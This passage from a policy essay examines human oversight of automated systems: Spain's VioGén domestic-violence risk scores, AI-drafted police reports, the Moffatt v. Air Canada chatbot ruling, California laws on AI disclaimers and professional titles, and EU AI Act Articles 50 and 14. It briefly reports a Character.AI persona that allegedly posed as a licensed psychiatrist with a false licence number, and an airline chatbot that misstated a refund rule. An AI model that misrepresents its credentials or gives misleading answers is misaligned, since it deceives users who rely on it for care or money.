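Other parts of the protocol change officers' procedures more. Officers must try to check the woman's account against other sources and reduce the number of questions they answer with "not known". They may redo the first assessment for up to 72 hours before it becomes final. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officers must also enter more information, which officials expect to make the predictions more accurate.

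Police must also reassess extreme-risk cases within 72 hours, high-risk cases within a week, medium-risk cases within 30 days and low-risk cases without a court order within 90 days. If a court grants a low-risk woman a protective order, police must do the first reassessment within 15 days of the original assessment. Had that rule applied to Hemid, police would have had to reassess her case at least a month before her husband killed her. A second form might have produced the same score, but an officer would have had an occasion to ask about the broken restraining order.

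The protocol also requires police to tell the woman her level and the main risk factors behind it. She may be best able to notice a wrong answer. This could help women like Luz, a victim from southern Spain who told the Times that police repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme.

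The ministry says the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software. The rule makes the officer responsible, but it doesn't show how often officers have exercised any judgement.

### Comparing the controls

The table compares the main controls by whether people can click through them, whether they leave a record and whether anyone has measured the errors they catch.

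| Control | Can people click through it? | Does it leave a record? | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders in Draft One | Yes, by deleting them | No record of edits | No known figure |
| Sign-off in Draft One | Yes | Only of the signature | No known figure |
| First draft kept under SB 524 | Not applicable, since the officer has no step to complete | Yes, the AI's original text | No known figure |
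| Doctor's review of a reply | Yes | Message systems can record edits | About a third in Biro's simulation |
| Officer's power to raise a VioGén score | Yes, by doing nothing | Yes, the answers and the result | No known figure, only the rate of agreement |
| Scheduled VioGén reassessment | Partly, by repeating earlier answers | Yes, a new assessment | No known figure |

Keeping the first draft may be the most valuable of the controls on police reports because, although it doesn't prevent errors directly, it lets an agency test the others. The agency could take 200 reports, compare each one and its draft with the recording, and count the errors that officers removed, missed or added. If officers removed most of the drafts' errors, Axon would have much better evidence for its safeguards than a log of signatures.

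Human review can work well in some settings, but success with one kind of error doesn't guarantee success with another. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctors in Biro's study did far worse, perhaps because a misheard word often looks odd in a sentence, while nothing in a fluent reply about a stomach bug shows that the child has something more dangerous.

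Planting false low VioGén scores in live cases would endanger women, but the ministry could use old cases in training. Officers would assess a woman whose later history the trainers know, some with the original score on screen and some without. If those who saw a mistaken low score missed danger signs that the others noticed, that would be evidence of overreliance, which the 95% figure can't provide.

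## Laws and rulings on implied authority

An officer who signs a machine's draft becomes responsible for it. Nobody signs a chatbot's answer, and in a case decided in 2024, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for an answer its chatbot gave.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt paid full price in both directions, applied in time and got no refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

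The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, ruled for the customer. The airline had argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website.

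Moffatt's claim amounted to negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada said the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

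The link in the chatbot's reply worked much like the source links under GOV.UK Chat's answers. Air Canada argued that the customer should have used it to check the reply. Rivers still found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot. That finding fits how people behaved in the experiment with the fictional AI system Theta, where participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could.

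### Whether a disclaimer would have helped the airline

Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection from liability. The ruling only weakly supports this, because Rivers didn't mention any disclaimer on the chatbot. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether those terms would have protected the airline.

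If the chat window had warned customers to confirm fares on the policy page, Air Canada could have argued that relying on the chatbot alone was unreasonable. Moffatt could have replied that a notice beside every answer gave no reason to doubt this one. The decision doesn't settle which argument would win. It is also a small-claims ruling that doesn't bind other courts, and it was made on written evidence in a case where the airline did not submit important documents.

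A lawsuit in Pennsylvania may test the defence more directly. On 1 May 2026 the state and its medical board sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI platform lets users create chatbot characters. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, the complaint alleges that a character named Emilie offered psychiatric assessments, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. The company says that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers, so users can't reasonably claim to have relied on what a character tells them.

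Moffatt's claim depended on reasonable reliance, which may matter less in Pennsylvania. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) notes that many states forbid anyone to use a protected medical title or claim to be authorised to practise, and that doing either may be enough for a violation. The disclaimer is also much less specific than Emilie's statement, because it is the same in every conversation, while a user who asks whether Emilie has a licence and receives a number has a direct answer.

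Legislators could also remove the defence that users were told they were dealing with a chatbot. A New York bill, which the state Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the Assembly, would stop chatbot operators from using that notice to disclaim liability under the bill, though they could still display it.

### Titles that a chatbot may not use

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, bans one kind of authority cue in the advertising and functions of AI systems. It extends existing bans on the false use of professional titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses them. It also prohibits any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice.

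The bill's author said people should be able to trust, for example, that a "nurse advice" chat box has a human nurse behind it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). The analysis also quotes an article about lifelike AI avatars that pose as medical experts in social media videos. Avatars persuade partly by their appearance, but the enacted text doesn't mention pictures, icons or other design elements. In *AI in Healthcare Faces New Guardrails Under California’s AB 489*, the law firm Smith Anderson nevertheless interprets the law as covering them.

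The table applies the enacted wording to four invented examples in which no licensed person is involved.

| What the user sees | Likely result under AB 489 |
|---|---|
| A chatbot named "Dr Lee, M.D." | Prohibited, because it uses a protected title and letters |
| "Ask a nurse" above the chat box | Prohibited, because the phrase implies a licensed human |
| A silent picture of someone in a white coat | Unclear, because the picture contains no term, letter or phrase |
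| "Doctor-level answers" | Unclear, because the phrase compares the software with a doctor but doesn't imply that a doctor is answering |

The third row is a considerable gap, since GOV.UK Chat's designers found that a logo alone made users see a tool as trustworthy. But a ban on design elements would be harder to apply, because an element such as a white coat can indicate a pharmacist, a laboratory worker or an actor in an advertisement as well as a doctor.

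The boards that license each health profession enforce AB 489. They can seek a court order against a developer or deployer, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) records its staff's view that existing law already prohibited this conduct in medicine, so for doctors' titles AB 489 mainly clarifies who can be held responsible. The board planned to have a code for tracking complaints by January 2026. It seems that no enforcement action under AB 489 had become public by November 2026. Holland & Knight describe the Pennsylvania case as the first in which a state medical board accused a chatbot of practising medicine.

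Banning a false title is better than leaving it in place with a warning, because the ban removes a reason for misplaced trust. But a chatbot that stops calling itself a nurse can still recommend the wrong dose in the same confident tone, since the ban doesn't make its advice more accurate.

### Claims to match a lawyer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has acted against DoNotPay for advertising its AI service as a "robot lawyer", a claim similar to "doctor-level answers". Blanchard and colleagues report a final order in January 2025 and a $193,000 payment for marketing the chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

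DoNotPay's customers knew they were buying software, so a notice that they were dealing with AI would not have corrected the misleading comparison with a lawyer. AB 489 concerns whether a licensed person is there, while the FTC's case concerned whether the company could support its claim about the software's quality. A company can therefore comply with one rule and break the other.

The order also addresses the conflict between marketing and disclaimers. If a company needs evidence for its advertising claims, a warning in the chat window has fewer unsupported claims to counteract.

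### A disclaimer that review removes

An earlier California law, AB 3030, has required disclaimers on some AI-written messages to patients since January 2025. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to contact a human. According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the disclaimer appears at the beginning of an email and throughout an online chat, and is spoken at the start of an audio message.

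The requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics a reason to have drafts checked, since most would presumably prefer to send messages without a disclaimer. But a quick skim removes the disclaimer just as a careful review does. Each planted error in Biro's simulation was missed by most of the doctors, and if they had been writing to real patients in California, they could legally have sent those replies without a disclaimer.

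Even so, the exemption may be worthwhile, because even poor review could prevent more harm than a disclaimer. Suppose 60 AI-drafted messages contain serious errors. If doctors correct a third of them, as they did in the simulation, the other 40 reach patients without a disclaimer. Without review, all 60 reach patients with a disclaimer, which would have to stop patients from acting on 20 of the errors, or a third, to do as well. The disclaimer on law-school questions reduced how often people followed wrong advice by only about a fifth, and even that result was borderline.

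But the advantage disappears if busy doctors catch fewer errors than patients would after seeing the disclaimer. Without a disclaimer, patients may also assume that a doctor wrote the message. They also lose the required instructions for reaching a human, which are probably more useful than the disclaimer because they tell a worried patient what to do.

A clinic could avoid the trade-off by reviewing messages and keeping the notice anyway, since AB 3030 exempts reviewed messages from the notice but doesn't forbid it. Lawmakers could also require evidence of review. California's SB 524 makes police agencies keep the AI's first draft, but AB 3030 has no such rule for clinics, so an auditor may be unable to tell what the doctor changed. According to Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024), AB 3030 lists no specific penalties, though licensing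 boards can discipline doctors who break it.

The European Union has a similar exemption with stricter conditions. Under its AI Act, organisations must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the draft guidelines require substantive oversight with clear accountability for the exemption, so having a human "check" the text isn't enough. This describes useful review better, but a regulator would still need evidence of what the editor did.

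### Two approaches in the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies mainly on notices (Article 50) and system design (Article 14). Article 50 requires developers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires hidden, machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* say such information will help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI".

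People who distrust AI may be more careful when they know they are dealing with it, but a notice that applies equally to every answer doesn't help them identify which one to doubt. Air Canada and Moffatt agreed, at least implicitly, that Moffatt hadn't been chatting with an employee, but knowing this would not have shown Moffatt that the refund rule in the reply was false.

From January 2027, California's AB 1609 will similarly require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose their customer service chatbots, and also to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a human within 15 minutes of a request during business hours. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) notes that the law exempts hospital communications about healthcare services. Customers can use a human agent as a second source only if they know what to ask. Moffatt telephoned Air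 Canada before the first flight and learned the approximate fare, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned when to apply for it.

Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, courts and public benefits. Developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
- remain aware of automation bias;
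- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse an output;
- stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The dates in the table come from Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and the Commission.

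| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks for generative systems on the market before August 2026 (Article 50) | 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight of systems used for listed high-risk purposes (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI built into products under EU safety law (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |

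Article 14 doesn't specify what an interface must look like, so developers might try to meet its duty on automation bias in different ways. One might use a training slide or a standing notice, since both can make overseers aware of the bias, but Skitka's students knew that their flight aid could fail and still followed its wrong instructions. Another might hide a risk score until the official has recorded an estimate, which would probably affect behaviour very differently. The Commission's long guidelines of July 2026 concern Article 50, and there seems to be no comparable guidance yet on the interfaces that Article 14 requires.

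The power to override has the same weakness. A regulator who checked only for an override option would have found one in VioGén, even though Spanish officers rarely used it.

The article has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, which includes some police face recognition. Generally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this in areas such as policing and border control. This structural control is weaker than the one in the Detroit settlement, which requires evidence that doesn't depend on the face.

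### Medical software that doctors can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that advises doctors. Under a 2016 law, such software can fall outside the definition of a device if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

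In its 2022 guidance, the FDA considered automation bias more dangerous in urgent decisions, when doctors don't have time to weigh other information. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

Unlike AB 3030, which rewards clinics for checking advice, this approach rewards developers for making it easier to check. But developers can provide the basis for a recommendation without knowing whether anyone will read it. A written rationale can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, as Theta's explanations did. To know whether doctors can review the basis in the time they have, a developer would need to test them with some wrong recommendations.

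### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which criticised the Loomis ruling on risk scores, also argues more broadly against laws of this kind. Green examined 41 policies and made two objections. The first is that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. The second is that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools seem safe enough to adopt, and lets agencies and vendors blame errors on the officials who were supposed to catch them.

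California's AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027, gives this argument some support. It requires healthcare organisations to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care. Its author acknowledged that a human in the loop "is not a panacea", citing a study in which advice from a biased AI model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. But according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the bill's 2 July version required only that clinicians retain "the ability" to exercise judgement. Under that wording, a hospital could comply even if its doctors accepted every AI suggestion.

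A companion bill, AB 2575, would have barred developers and deployers of such systems from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override an output was a separate cause of the harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which leaves vendors free to make that argument in court. His stated objections concerned other provisions, including the role of a labour official without medical expertise, so the veto doesn't necessarily mean he thought clinicians should bear the blame.

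Defenders of oversight can reply that vague rules cause these faults. A law can specify who reviews an output, what they see first and how many errors they must catch, and a regulator can test whether they do. The trial with student teachers supports this view, since those who decided before seeing misleading advice did about as well as those without AI.

Utah set numerical requirements for a pilot, announced in October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne medicines from photographs of patients' faces. Holland & Knight report that physicians review every prescription at first, and only a sample of at least 10% by the final phase. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", presumably findings that should block a prescription.

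These conditions are much easier to audit than a duty to remain aware of automation bias, but agreement is a risky measure if physicians see the AI's choice first. Suppose that 80 of the AI's 1,000 prescriptions are wrong and that physicians agree with all the right ones. If they also accept half of the wrong ones, agreement is 96% and the AI advances. If they decide before seeing its choice and get every case right, agreement is 92% and it doesn't. The AI is the same in both cases, so a regulator would need to specify when physicians see its choice as well as the threshold.

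In the final phase, if 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has about a 35% chance of containing none of them. A larger sample, or one aimed at patients with other health problems, would lower that risk.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. His disagreement with the defenders of oversight is therefore partly about who must produce the evidence, and when. Article 14 lets a developer build in the means of oversight without first proving that officials will use them well, while Green's proposal would prevent an agency from adopting an algorithm without that proof.

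His first requirement goes further than any test of an interface. Even if officials caught every error in a risk score, the public could still object to using group statistics to decide whether one person goes to prison.
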